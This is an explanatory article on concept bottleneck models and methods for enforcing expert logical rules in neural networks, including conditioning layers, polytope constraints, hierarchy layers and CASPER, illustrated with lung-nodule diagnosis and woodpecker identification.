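# Combining expert logical rules with learned concept models

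## What does it mean to combine expert rules with learned concepts?

Combining expert rules with learned concepts means using two sources of knowledge in one machine learning model. From labelled examples, the model learns to recognise concepts, which are properties of a case that people can understand. People who know the field also write logical rules about how these concepts relate to each other and to the final decision. Much of the work concerns images, and many applications are in medicine because doctors already use written criteria to make diagnoses.

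Lung nodules are a convenient example. *The role of radiological imaging in differentiating malignant and benign pulmonary nodules* (Deng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a nodule as a rounded or irregular opacity on a scan, up to 30 mm across and surrounded by air-filled lung. *FI-CBL* (Utkin, Konstantinov and Kirpichenko, 2024) describes a nodule by two properties, its contour and its inclusion (the look of its interior). The contour is smooth, grainy or spiculated. *The diagnostic value of CT-based radiomics nomogram* describes spicules as strands that radiate from the nodule's margin into the lung without reaching the pleura, the lung's outer lining. The inclusion is homogeneous or necrotic, meaning that it contains dead tissue. The diagnosis is benign or malignant (cancerous), and most nodules are benign.

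### Concept models

Contour and inclusion are concepts: human-understandable properties of a case that a model predicts, each with two or more possible values. The diagnosis is the label. An ordinary image classifier goes straight from pixels to label, and a doctor who wants to know whether it found spicules has no place to look. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design that does have such a place. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes

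y = f(g(x)),

where x is the scan, g is the set of concept detectors that turn the scan into concept values, and f turns those values into the label y. If g outputs "spiculated" and "homogeneous", f receives those two values and no pixels. Similar models existed by 2009, for recognising faces and animals, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy.

Training requires cases for which people have recorded both the concepts and the label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them. Independent training fits g to the scans and their recorded concepts, and separately fits f to the recorded concepts and labels, so that f first receives a detector's mistakes when the model is already in use. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, which lets f adjust to the errors the detectors make. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

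label loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ × concept loss(g(x), c).

A loss is a number that grows with the error, c stands for the recorded concepts, and λ sets the weight of the concepts relative to the label. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose middle layer is not tied to the concepts. As λ grows without limit, joint training becomes sequential training.

Koh and colleagues tested these models on grading knee arthritis from 0 to 3 in x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on identifying 200 bird species in photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the knees, the joint and sequential models had a root mean square error of 0.418, slightly better than a standard network's 0.441, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match that network. The bottleneck did reduce accuracy on the birds, where the standard network misclassified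 17.5% of the test photographs, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two bottleneck models about 24%. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, still list an accuracy gap to opaque models among the design's weaknesses.

In return, a CBM allows intervention, in which a person corrects a predicted concept and the model recomputes its label. Suppose the contour detector outputs "smooth" and f outputs "benign". If a radiologist sees spicules and corrects the contour value, f runs again and the label may switch to malignant. The correction changes only a value in the model, not the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still make its predicted grade more accurate.

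They simulated interventions by replacing the model's concept values with those radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training did best once all ten values were correct, presumably because its f was trained on true values. A joint model with a small λ (0.01) did slightly worse after correction than before. The neurons in its middle layer were named after clinical concepts but had drifted from their meanings, so the true values were the wrong inputs for its f.

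Some networks predict the concepts and the label in parallel, rather than predicting the label from the concepts. On the bird task, such a network had the lowest error of all, 16.2%, but correcting its concepts (intervention) does not change the predicted label. In *Survival Concept-Based Learning Models*, however, Kirpichenko, Utkin and colleagues (2025) built both layouts to predict the time until an event such as death, and the version with the bottleneck performed better.

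The bottleneck also restricts information less than its name suggests. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that an ordinary CBM has no explicit mechanism to keep unrelated information out of the part of the network reserved for a concept. For example, a contour detector's output might carry some information about the nodule's size, which f could use. This matters for rules because a rule that uses "spiculated" relies on the concept's output representing only spiculation.

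### From a sentence to a formula

CBMs typically learn f from data, as Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, observe. Yet a radiologist could write down part of f without any data. An expert rule is a logical function of concepts, and usually the label, that an expert says must be true. Take

IF contour is spiculated THEN malignant.

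The IF part is the antecedent and the THEN part is the consequent. Only one kind of nodule breaks the rule, a spiculated one that is benign. Every other nodule either has no spicules or is malignant, so the rule is equivalent to

NOT spiculated OR malignant.

The table works through the four possible cases. Its last column shows a stronger rule, "spiculated IF AND ONLY IF malignant", for comparison.

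| Spiculated | Malignant | IF spiculated THEN malignant | Spiculated IF AND ONLY IF malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true |
| yes | no | false | false |
| no | yes | true | false |
| no | no | true | true |

A nodule without spicules satisfies the IF-THEN rule whatever its diagnosis. A model whose detector never reported spicules would therefore never break the rule, which is one reason why satisfying a rule is weak evidence that a model works. The rule can also be used to infer contour from diagnosis. If a biopsy shows that a nodule is benign, the rule implies that its contour is smooth or grainy.

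Since contour has three values, "NOT spiculated" is the same as "smooth OR grainy", and the rule becomes "smooth OR grainy OR malignant". A statement joined by OR like this is called a clause. A rule with more conditions becomes a longer clause. For example, Utkin and colleagues' rule "IF contour is spiculated AND inclusion is necrosis THEN malignant" becomes "smooth OR grainy OR homogeneous OR malignant". Several rules together form a set of clauses joined by AND, called conjunctive normal form, and any set of rules over such concepts can be written this way. Rules can also require that a concept be absent. In an example from Mirhaji and colleagues, a bee is a green metallic sweat bee if it has a green head and thorax AND pollen on its hind legs AND NOT a fuzzy body AND NOT dense hair on its hind legs.

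An expert rule excludes some combinations of concept and label values, and the combinations that break no rule are called admissible states. Three contours, two inclusions and two diagnoses make 12 combinations. The rule "IF spiculated THEN malignant" removes two of them, the spiculated benign nodule with a homogeneous interior and the one with necrosis, which leaves ten admissible states. The rule used by Utkin and colleagues has a two-part antecedent and removes only one combination.

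"IF AND ONLY IF" removes far more states than IF-THEN. It also excludes every malignant nodule that is smooth or grainy, which leaves six admissible states out of 12. People often say "if" when they mean "if and only if", or the reverse, and here the choice affects how often the rule is wrong. Deng and colleagues studied 200 nodules, all with a diagnosis from tissue, and found that 62 of the 88 malignant ones and 32 of the 112 benign ones were spiculated. The IF-THEN rule fails on the 32 spiculated benign nodules. The IF AND ONLY IF rule fails on those and on the 26 malignant nodules without spicules, 58 in all. Even the IF-THEN rule is therefore a useful rule of thumb, included here as an illustration and not as a diagnostic standard.

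The two forms of rule also constrain probabilities differently. If a contour detector gives spiculation a probability of 0.9, the IF-THEN rule requires the probability of malignancy to be at least 0.9, because it allows no benign spiculated nodules. Other evidence can raise that probability. Under IF AND ONLY IF, it must be exactly 0.9. Konstantinov and Utkin (2024), in *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning*, tried both forms on an artificial problem in which the cases were points in a square and the label was 2 exactly when two concepts were both 2. They trained a network on the concepts without any labels. The network could reconstruct the label with the IF-THEN rule, although that rule set only a lower limit on the probability that the label was 2. With IF AND ONLY IF, the two concepts determined that probability completely.

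Konstantinov and Utkin count any logical function of the concepts as a rule, whether it links them to the label or only to each other. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives a simple example of mutual exclusion, in which an item cannot belong to both Clothes and Goods. Such a rule can still change the final answer, because f computes the label from the concepts. The lung example already contains one, since a contour has exactly one of three values. The people who set up the concepts chose this restriction, and radiologists do not always share it. The nodules of Deng and colleagues could be both lobulated (with a bumpy outline) and spiculated, so the margin would need several yes-or-no concepts instead of one concept with exclusive values.

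### Induction and deduction

Inductive learning generalises from examples, while deduction draws conclusions from stated rules. Training a contour detector on labelled scans and fitting f to recorded diagnoses are both inductive. Using the rule to conclude "this nodule is malignant" from "this contour is spiculated" is deductive.

Examples may simply be too few. Utkin and colleagues work through a made-up set of ten images:

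| Contour | Inclusion | Diagnosis | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| smooth | homogeneous | benign | 2 |
| grainy | homogeneous | benign | 2 |
| spiculated | homogeneous | malignant | 4 |
| grainy | necrosis | malignant | 2 |

Only four of the 12 combinations occur in the set, and none is a smooth nodule that contains necrosis. A model could easily learn from two images that smooth nodules are always benign, which would be dangerous. Deng and colleagues found smooth margins in 9 of their 88 malignant nodules, and *Tips and Tricks in Thoracic Radiology for Beginners* puts the share at 21 to 33%.

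Larger training sets can mislead too. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, so the background alone identified the species during training. When they shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the CBMs between 48 and 50%. Concepts helped because many species with the same wing colour appeared against different backgrounds, which weakened the false association between background and colour. But these CBMs learned everything from data, and they still misclassified about half of the birds.

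Expert rules do not depend on how many images have been collected, but they cannot be applied directly to an image. A person or model must first determine from the scan whether a nodule is, for example, spiculated. This is hard even for specialists. Deng and colleagues had two radiologists, with 12 and 15 years of experience in chest imaging, read the same 50 cases. Their agreement on spiculation had a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A rule can also leave cases undecided. "IF spiculated THEN malignant" gives no conclusion for the 106 nodules in that study that had no spicules.

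Medical expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s relied on rules alone. The best known is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. It had about 600 rules. Under one of them, an anaerobic, gram-negative rod found in the blood is a bacteroides, with a certainty of 0.9, if it probably entered through the gut. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, describes how slow it was to develop such rules. An expert told an engineer what to add, the engineer changed the program and reran old cases, the two discussed any errors, and the expert tried new cases until another fault appeared. The builders had assumed that an expert could write a rule without studying the others, but some experts needed to see similar rules before they could judge how certain a new one should be. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*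 (2026) calls this difficulty the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, and describes the great strength of expert systems as letting people inspect each step of the reasoning. People had to supply the findings for each case as well as the rules. MYCIN got its facts by questioning the physician, as *The Structure of the MYCIN System* explains, and *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality* lists the time this took among the obstacles to clinical use.

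A concept detector can take over entering findings, at least those visible in an image. People must still write the rules, and they must now also label concepts in the training images.

The idea of joining rules to neural networks is older than the CBM. It belongs to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. In 1994, Towell and Shavlik were already inserting rules into a network with their system KBANN. Konstantinov and Utkin brought the idea to concept models in February 2024. They present their work as a way to combine inductive and deductive learning, and they state that they are the first to formulate the problem of expert rules for concept-based learning. Their claim covers only concept-based learning. A few months later, Utkin and colleagues listed earlier methods outside that area that express rules through a network's neurons or its training loss.

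### Where a rule can enter a model

Developers can build a rule into the model's structure, add it to the training loss, or apply it at inference, when the trained model makes a prediction about a new case.

Building a rule into the structure means arranging the network so that no setting of its weights can produce a forbidden output, which makes the rule a hard one. Konstantinov and Utkin do this with a special final layer. Designers can also build in looser knowledge, for instance by fixing the sign of a weight so that a concept can only raise the score for a disease. Such a constraint may limit how much the model gains from human corrections. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which tests CBMs on synthetic benchmarks, reports a case in which the constraint reduced to zero the weight on a concept whose detector did no better than chance. The constrained model was more accurate when nobody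 corrected it. When a person corrected every concept, it gained only 1 to 2 points, while the unconstrained model gained about 8 and overtook it. With its weight at zero, the concept could not affect the constrained model's output, whether its value came from the detector or from a person's correction.

A rule in the training loss adds a penalty whenever the network's output breaks it, so training pushes the weights toward outputs that comply. Such a rule is soft, meaning that the network can still break it. Utkin and colleagues note that this method does not guarantee that the outputs will follow the rule, even for cases in the training set, because training may produce a network that breaks the rule if doing so reduces its error elsewhere.

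At inference, the rules are applied to what the model has already learned. Utkin and colleagues estimate the probabilities of concept values from counts in the training images, then adjust those probabilities to fit the rules before judging a new image. Mirhaji and colleagues do not change the classifier. Their system, FLUENT, weighs the predicted label and each predicted concept by how often that kind of prediction has been wrong, then selects the expert's rule that fits them best. It shows the user that rule as the explanation, with pictures of the rule's concepts. The explanation is an interpretation of the predictions in the field's vocabulary, and Mirhaji and colleagues state explicitly that it does not reconstruct how the classifier reached its decision.

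## How can a network be built so that it never breaks the rules?

Konstantinov and Utkin design the network's last layer, which they call a concept head, so that its output always follows the rules. The earlier layers are those of any image network and turn a picture into a list of numbers. The head converts these numbers into a probability for every value of every concept, and its arithmetic keeps the probabilities within the rules for any input and any weights. The head treats the label as one more concept, number zero, and outputs it alongside the others. No separate function f computes the label from the concepts, so the model is not a CBM. Konstantinov and Utkin leave combining their heads with CBMs to further research.

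### Removing the forbidden states

Their worked example concerns two birds, the red-headed woodpecker and the European green woodpecker. One concept is the colour of the head (red or green), and another is the shape of the bill (chisel, dagger or all-purpose). This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states. The expert rule is

IF head is red AND bill is dagger or all-purpose THEN red-headed woodpecker.

As a clause, it becomes "red-headed woodpecker OR green head OR chisel bill". It forbids two of the 12 states:

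| Bird | Head | Chisel bill | Dagger bill | All-purpose bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red-headed woodpecker | red | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| red-headed woodpecker | green | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| green woodpecker | red | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| green woodpecker | green | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The rule still allows some odd states, such as a red-headed woodpecker with a green head. Excluding those would take a second rule.

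The simplest head begins with a score for each of the 12 states. A softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, which gives a joint distribution. This distribution may put some probability on the forbidden states. The head therefore multiplies it by a mask, which is 1 for each admissible state and 0 for each forbidden one, and rescales the result so that it sums to 1 again:

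new probability of state j = (old probability of j × mask of j) / (sum of the old probabilities of all admissible states).

In probability theory this operation is called conditioning, and the result is the distribution given that the rule is true. The network finds the marginal probability of one concept value, such as a red head, by adding up the probabilities of all the states that contain it.

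Suppose the network gives each state a probability of 1/12. After masking, each of the ten admissible states has a probability of 1/10. The probability of a red-headed woodpecker rises from 0.5 to 0.6, that of a red head falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and that of a chisel bill rises from 0.33 to 0.4. The rule alone causes these changes, without any evidence from a photograph.

### How a rule changes the probability of its own antecedent

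A smaller case shows why a red head became less likely. Take the rule "IF spiculated THEN malignant" and a scan for which the network gives spiculation a probability of 0.8 and malignancy 0.3. If the two are independent, multiplication gives the joint distribution in the third column:

| Spiculated | Malignant | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.24 | 0.545 |
| yes | no | 0.56 | 0 |
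| no | yes | 0.06 | 0.136 |
| no | no | 0.14 | 0.318 |

The rule removes the second row. The other rows sum to 0.44, and dividing each by 0.44 gives the last column. Malignancy now has a probability of 0.30/0.44 = 0.682 and spiculation 0.24/0.44 = 0.545. The rule raises the probability of its consequent, malignancy, as expected, but it also lowers the probability of its antecedent, spiculation.

This happens with any IF-THEN rule, whether or not the concepts are independent. Let s be the probability of the antecedent, m that of the consequent, and v the probability that the rule is broken (0.56 here). Conditioning changes s to (s − v)/(1 − v), which is never higher than s, and m to m/(1 − v), which is never lower than m. The conflict between "probably spiculated" and "probably benign" could come from an error in either estimate, and conditioning adjusts both. The more extreme estimate changes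 less. If the probability of spiculation starts at 0.99 instead of 0.8, it ends at 0.967, and the probability of malignancy ends at 0.977. An overconfident contour detector's errors can therefore make the diagnosis wrong.

Even a correct detector can do harm if the rule has exceptions, and 32 of Deng and colleagues' 94 spiculated nodules were benign. A head with this hard rule can never output "spiculated and benign" for them. If such a nodule is labeled as both in the training set, the network cannot fit both labels, because the probability of spiculation may not exceed that of malignancy. If the two errors are weighted equally, the network's best fit for that nodule is to give spiculation and malignancy a probability of 0.5 each.

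Conditioning also allows intervention. If a radiologist confirms the spicules, only the first row of the table remains and malignancy becomes certain. If the radiologist rules them out, the last two rows remain, and the probability of malignancy returns to 0.136/(0.136 + 0.318) = 0.3.

### The region of allowed probabilities

The same example can be plotted with the probability of spiculation on the horizontal axis and the probability of malignancy on the vertical axis. Each admissible state is a corner of the unit square: (0, 0) for neither, (0, 1) for malignant only and (1, 1) for both. The marginals of any distribution over these states are a weighted average of the three corners, so they lie in the triangle between them, where malignancy is at least as probable as spiculation. Conditioning moves the network's first estimate from (0.8, 0.3), outside the triangle, to (0.545, 0.682), inside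 it.

With more concepts, the triangle becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. The birds have seven concept values (two species, two head colours and three bills), so a set of marginals is a point with seven coordinates. The ten admissible states are the polytope's corners, or vertices. A polytope can be described by its vertices or by its faces, each given by a linear inequality like "malignancy ≥ spiculation". Konstantinov and Utkin use both descriptions.

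A point inside the polytope guarantees only that some joint distribution over allowed states has the point's coordinates as its marginals. Suppose an output head gives probability 0.4 to a red-headed woodpecker with a red head and a dagger bill, 0.4 to a green woodpecker with a green head and a dagger bill, and 0.2 to a green woodpecker with a red head and a chisel bill. All three states obey the rule. The marginals are 0.6 for a green woodpecker, 0.6 for a red head and 0.8 for a dagger bill. A user who picks the most probable value of each concept gets a green woodpecker with a red head and a dagger bill, which the rule forbids. To avoid this, the model has to output the most probable complete state.

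### Four output layers and their costs

Konstantinov and Utkin describe four heads, which differ in how they reach a point in the polytope.

| Head | What the network produces | What the head stores | Size for the birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | a score for every state | the mask | 12 entries |
| Admissible-state | a score for each admissible state | a matrix that puts these states in their places among all states | 12 × 10 |
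| Vertex | a weight for each admissible state | the vertices, with one row per concept value | 7 × 10 |
| Constraints | a point inside the polytope | one inequality per clause, plus the basic laws of probability | 1 clause inequality |

The base head, already described, computes scores for forbidden states and then discards them, so Konstantinov and Utkin advise against using it in practice. They see a use for it when rules change from case to case, or when conflicting rules apply to different parts of a dataset, because only the mask has to change.

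The admissible-state head computes scores for only the ten allowed states. Given the same scores for those states, it produces the same probabilities as the base head, because the forbidden scores cancel when the base head rescales. But someone must first list every state and test it against the rules, and the number of states is the product of the number of values that each concept and the label can take. Twenty yes-or-no concepts and a yes-or-no label make 2,097,152 states.

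The vertex head avoids building the full joint distribution. It multiplies the weights of the admissible states by a matrix of their marginals that is computed before training. This matrix has one row per concept value, 42 in the larger example, instead of one per state. It still needs one column per admissible state, and a single rule with two conditions would leave 1,835,008 admissible states.

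The constraints head doesn't need a list of states. Given one point strictly inside the polytope, it maps the network's output to another point inside it. The computation per case grows as (b + s) × s, where b is the number of clauses and s the number of concept values. With one clause and 42 values, that is 43 × 42 = 1,806, compared with nearly two million admissible states. Konstantinov and Utkin recommend this head only when the admissible states far outnumber the clauses and values combined. Converting the rules to clauses can itself take a lot of computation, so the head suits rules that have a short conjunctive normal form.

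Designers can often make the list of states much shorter before choosing a head. Concepts that appear in no rule get their own ordinary output layers. If only some of a concept's values appear in a rule, the head merges the rest into one value, and a separate output layer later divides that value's probability among them. For the rule "IF spiculated THEN malignant", the head leaves out the inclusion and merges "smooth" and "grainy" into "not spiculated". This reduces the 12 states of the lung example to four, of which three are admissible.

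Merging can greatly reduce the number of states. The bird data of Koh and colleagues, with 112 yes-or-no attributes and 200 species, have about 10³⁶ possible states. Konstantinov and Utkin give a fuller rule for the red-headed woodpecker that mentions the colours of its head, back, breast, crown and wings and two bill shapes. For that rule alone, the network needs only 192 merged states. Merging helps less as experts add rules, because each new rule may mention values that the others don't.

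### One inequality per clause is not enough

The constraints head rests on a claim that turns out to be false. Konstantinov and Utkin translate each clause into the inequality "the probabilities of its parts sum to at least 1". The bird rule becomes

P(red-headed woodpecker) + P(green head) + P(chisel bill) ≥ 1.

They state that these inequalities, together with the basic laws of probability, describe the allowed marginals exactly for any set of rules.

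For a single clause this is correct. A strip of length 1 can represent all possible cases, and each part of the clause gets a piece as long as its probability. If the pieces add up to at least 1, they can be arranged to cover the whole strip. At least one part is then true in every case, so the clause always holds.

With several clauses the claim can fail. Let a be a finding and b and c two diagnoses, and suppose that experts supply these rules:

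- IF a THEN b
- IF a THEN c
- NOT (b AND c)

If a were true, b and c would both be true, which the third rule forbids. So a must be false, and its probability must be 0. But the three inequalities, P(b) ≥ P(a), P(c) ≥ P(a) and P(b) + P(c) ≤ 1, all hold when every probability is 1/2. The constraints head could therefore assign a probability of 1/2 to a finding that the rules make impossible.

The mistake is in how the clauses are combined. Konstantinov and Utkin correctly prove that a joint distribution satisfies the whole rule set exactly when it satisfies every clause. But each inequality guarantees only that some joint distribution satisfies its own clause, and that distribution may differ from one clause to the next. In the example, the first two clauses can both hold at probabilities of 1/2 only if b and c are always true together, whereas the third can hold only if they are never true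 together.

The same failure can occur with sensible rules that leave every finding possible. Suppose that smooth, lobulated and spiculated are separate yes-or-no concepts and that no two of them may occur together. Each pair of probabilities must then sum to at most 1, and a probability of 1/2 for each concept satisfies all three inequalities. But the three probabilities then sum to 1.5, which is impossible for mutually exclusive findings. The problem disappears if the margin is a single concept with three values, because the probabilities of those values always sum to 1.

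Adding the logical consequences of the rules helps in some cases. The rules about a, b and c imply the clause "NOT a", whose inequality forces the probability of a to 0. The rules for the three exclusive margins yield no further clauses, so the gap remains in that case. A short list of inequalities that is always exact is unlikely to exist, because linear programming, a fast standard method, could use it to decide whether any set of clauses can be satisfied, which would imply P = NP. The clause inequalities may not even detect contradictions. If every clause joins at least two different yes-or-no concepts, setting every probability to 1/2 satisfies all the inequalities, even when no state obeys all the rules.

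The constraints head therefore loses the guarantee once several clauses interact. Its inequalities can admit forbidden sets of marginals, though they never exclude allowed ones. The base and admissible-state heads keep the guarantee, and so does the vertex head if its vertices come from a list of admissible states. Konstantinov and Utkin also suggest calculating the vertices from the inequalities, but this would introduce the same error. In the example with a, b and c, the impossible point at 1/2 would become one of the stored vertices. A year later, Kirpichenko and colleagues, including Utkin, returned to expert rules in their paper's conclusion, but only to propose extending them to survival analysis.

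### What the experiments found

Konstantinov and Utkin tested the approach on two artificial tasks. The first is the square of random points on which the network recovered a label it had never been given. One concept divides the square into left and right halves, and a second divides it into three horizontal stripes. A third, shaped like an L, does not affect the label. The label is 2 where the right half overlaps the middle stripe, which is half the height of the square. Outside that region, neither the IF-THEN rule, which allows any probability there, nor the training loss, which is computed without labels, pushes the network toward label 1.

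The second task uses 5,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, each coloured white or blue at random. The digit and the colour are the concepts. Odd blue digits and even white digits have label 1, and all others have label 2, so predicting the label requires both concepts. The digit, colour and label can combine into 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 states, of which the rule allows 20.

Konstantinov and Utkin compared three heads on this task: the admissible-state head with the rule, the same head without the rule, and separate outputs for each concept. They varied how much of the data was labeled and measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The three heads performed almost equally well when half of the data was labeled, but the head with the rule was consistently better than the separate outputs when there were few labels.

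The design of the head explains why the gain appears there. The training loss skips any concept whose value is missing, but the head links the concepts through the states they share. Suppose an image has a recorded label of 1 and no recorded digit. If the network can tell that the digit is blue, training on the label also raises the probabilities of the odd digits. The rule thus lets the network learn about one concept from the label of another. With more labels, the network can learn the same relation from examples.

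This was a favourable test, because the rule given to the head was the one that had generated the labels. A rule like the one for spicules, which has exceptions in a third of the cases it covers, would also give the head some wrong information. The experiment did not test whether such a rule would help more than it hurt.

### Raising only the consequent

Other hard-constraint layers resolve the conflict between antecedent and consequent differently. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) deals with class hierarchies, in which every member of a subclass also belongs to the class above it. For example, an x-ray of the stomach is also an x-ray of the gastrointestinal system. If A is a subclass of B, the paper's layer leaves the output for A unchanged and sets the output for B to the larger of the two. B is then never less probable than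 A, so no threshold can produce the answer "A but not B".

For the nodule, this layer would keep spiculation at 0.8 and raise malignancy from 0.3 to 0.8. Earlier methods sometimes gave the subclass the smaller value instead, which would lower spiculation to 0.3. All these outputs obey the rule, but they would lead a doctor to quite different conclusions.

The layer needs a loss function designed for it. Suppose a nodule is malignant but has no spicules, and the network outputs 0.3 for spiculation and 0.1 for malignancy before the layer is applied. The layer copies the 0.3 to malignancy, so an ordinary loss would raise malignancy by raising the spiculation output, and the network would learn to find spicules where there are none. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz changed the loss so that a subclass can support its parent class only in training cases that belong to the subclass. In this example,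 training then lowers spiculation and raises malignancy directly. In a synthetic test with nine nested classes, the new loss increased the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.938 to 0.974. The full method also outperformed the leading earlier models on 20 real datasets.

A year later, *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) allowed rules with several conditions and with negation. For example, an image showing the abdomen, but neither its middle nor its upper part, must show the lower abdomen. The paper restricts negation so that the rules never depend on each other in a circle. The layer can then find the smallest set of classes that includes the network's predictions and obeys the rules, in time proportional to the number of rules. Because the layer can only add classes, it would respond to a false report of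 spicules by adding a diagnosis of malignancy and could not remove the report. The rules also cannot express "not both b and c", because each one must end in a class to add.

### Conditioning without listing the states

Researchers had used masking and rescaling in neural networks before Konstantinov and Utkin applied them to concepts. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) used the same formula to constrain sets of labels. Their layer multiplies the network's distribution by a function that is 1 where the rules hold and 0 elsewhere, then divides by the total.

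Their main advance was to compute this total without listing the states. They represent both the distribution and the rules as circuits, which are networks of additions and multiplications. For 20 independent yes-or-no concepts, a circuit can multiply 20 factors instead of storing over a million probabilities. If the two circuits split the variables in compatible ways, the time to compute the total grows with the product of their sizes. A second version puts the learned weights inside the rule circuit, so forbidden states never receive any probability. The first version corresponds to the base head and the second to the admissible-state head.

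Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on finding the shortest path in a small network, ranking types of sushi by a person's preferences, and finding the cheapest path across a 12 × 12 map from the game Warcraft II. The table compares a neural network that uses the layer with the same neural network without constraints. "Valid" means the answer obeys the rules, and "correct" means it matches the recorded answer exactly.

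| Task | Valid, no constraints | Valid, with layer | Correct, no constraints | Correct, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 7.0% | 100% | 5.6% | 37.6% |
| Sushi preferences | 2.7% | 100% | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Warcraft map | 56.9% | 100% | 55.0% | 78.2% |

The layer also did better than networks trained with a penalty for broken rules, which produced valid answers in 61 to 96% of cases. Every answer from the layer was valid, but on the first two tasks most were wrong, because a network that obeys the rules can still pick the wrong answer from those the rules allow. On 12 hierarchical datasets, the layer and Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's 2020 method both always obeyed the hierarchy, but the layer gave more exactly correct answers on 11 and about as many on the other.

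Even with circuits, a complicated set of rules can require a lot of computation, because the circuit may need to be very large. Researchers are still working on this problem.

### Larger rule sets

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) does not compute the total. Its layer goes through the concepts one at a time, in an order chosen by the user. For each concept, it works out which values are still permitted given the earlier choices. If the network's most probable value is permitted, the layer leaves that concept's probabilities unchanged. Otherwise, it raises the probability of the most probable permitted value just above the others. In the paper's example, the rule requires a shape to be yellow, but the network gives yellow 0.3, a second colour 0.5 and a third 0.2. The layer raises yellow to 0.405 and lowers the second colour to 0.395.

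The guarantee applies to the most probable value of each concept, so it rules out the forbidden green woodpecker that separate marginals could produce. However, the result depends on the order in which the layer handles the concepts, and the same scan, network and rule can lead to opposite diagnoses. If the layer handles the nodule's spiculation first, it keeps the spicules and raises the probability of malignancy to just above 0.5. If it handles malignancy first, it keeps "benign" and lowers the probability of spiculation to just below 0.5. The next table compares these results with those of the other layers, all applied to the untrained starting values.

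| Method | Spiculated | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Conditioning | 0.545 | 0.682 |
| Raising the consequent | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CASPER, spiculation first | 0.80 | just above 0.5 |
| CASPER, malignancy first | just below 0.5 | 0.30 |

Choosing values in sequence could leave a later concept with no permitted value. To prevent this, Konathala and colleagues derive extra clauses before training. For the rules about a, b and c, with a first in the order, this step derives "NOT a", so the layer never chooses a. The computation required grows exponentially with the largest number of earlier concepts to which any one concept is tied, directly or through later ones. With yes-or-no concepts, ten such ties multiply the computation by about 2,000, and 40 multiply it by about two trillion. The method thus suits large rule sets in which each concept interacts with only a few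 others.

On Warcraft maps of 30 × 30 squares, all of CASPER's paths were valid, compared with 6.4% for the network alone. Only 12.1% of CASPER's paths were also optimal, compared with 5.1% for the network alone. The semantic probabilistic layer and the other exact methods exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example. CASPER also handled sums of 1,024 handwritten digits, with each pass through the training data taking about four minutes, while the older exact methods worked only for sums of two digits.

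Most of the benefit came from applying the CASPER layer to finished predictions. On 12 × 12 maps, an ordinary network found the cheapest path 59.7% of the time. Adding the layer after training raised this to 78.3%, and using it during training too gave 78.7%. Training with the layer and then removing it gave 57.8%, slightly less than the ordinary network.

On maps of this size, Ahmed and colleagues trained the semantic probabilistic layer and found exactly correct paths in 78.2% of cases, but the layer ran out of time in Konathala and colleagues' comparison. The two studies set up the computation differently, and Konathala and colleagues expressed a path as a sequence of steps. How well an exact method scales can depend on how the rules are written as well as on what they mean.

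More general software for such layers is also available. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) lists PiShield, a 2024 system whose layers guarantee that outputs obey the constraints for any input. The paper also warns that several different meanings of the concepts may satisfy the same constraints.

### Fixing which concepts may influence which

Experts sometimes know which concepts matter for a decision without knowing an exact rule. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* presents CREAM, a CBM that uses this kind of knowledge. The expert draws a graph with arrows between concepts and from concepts to labels. Wherever the graph has no arrow, a mask sets the corresponding connection in the network to zero. In a graph for pictures of clothing, "Clothes" points to "Tops", and "Tops" points to the labels T-shirt, pullover and shirt. Of the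 concepts, only "Tops" can then directly affect the score for T-shirt. For mutually exclusive concepts, a softmax makes their probabilities sum to 1.

The mask guarantees that some influences are absent, but not that the network follows a logical rule. An arrow from "Clothes" to "Tops" allows "Clothes" to affect "Tops", but training determines how strongly, and whether it makes "Tops" more or less likely. The network can still give "Tops" a high probability and "Clothes" a low one. CREAM can therefore not enforce a rule such as "IF spiculated THEN malignant", although it can enforce mutual exclusion.

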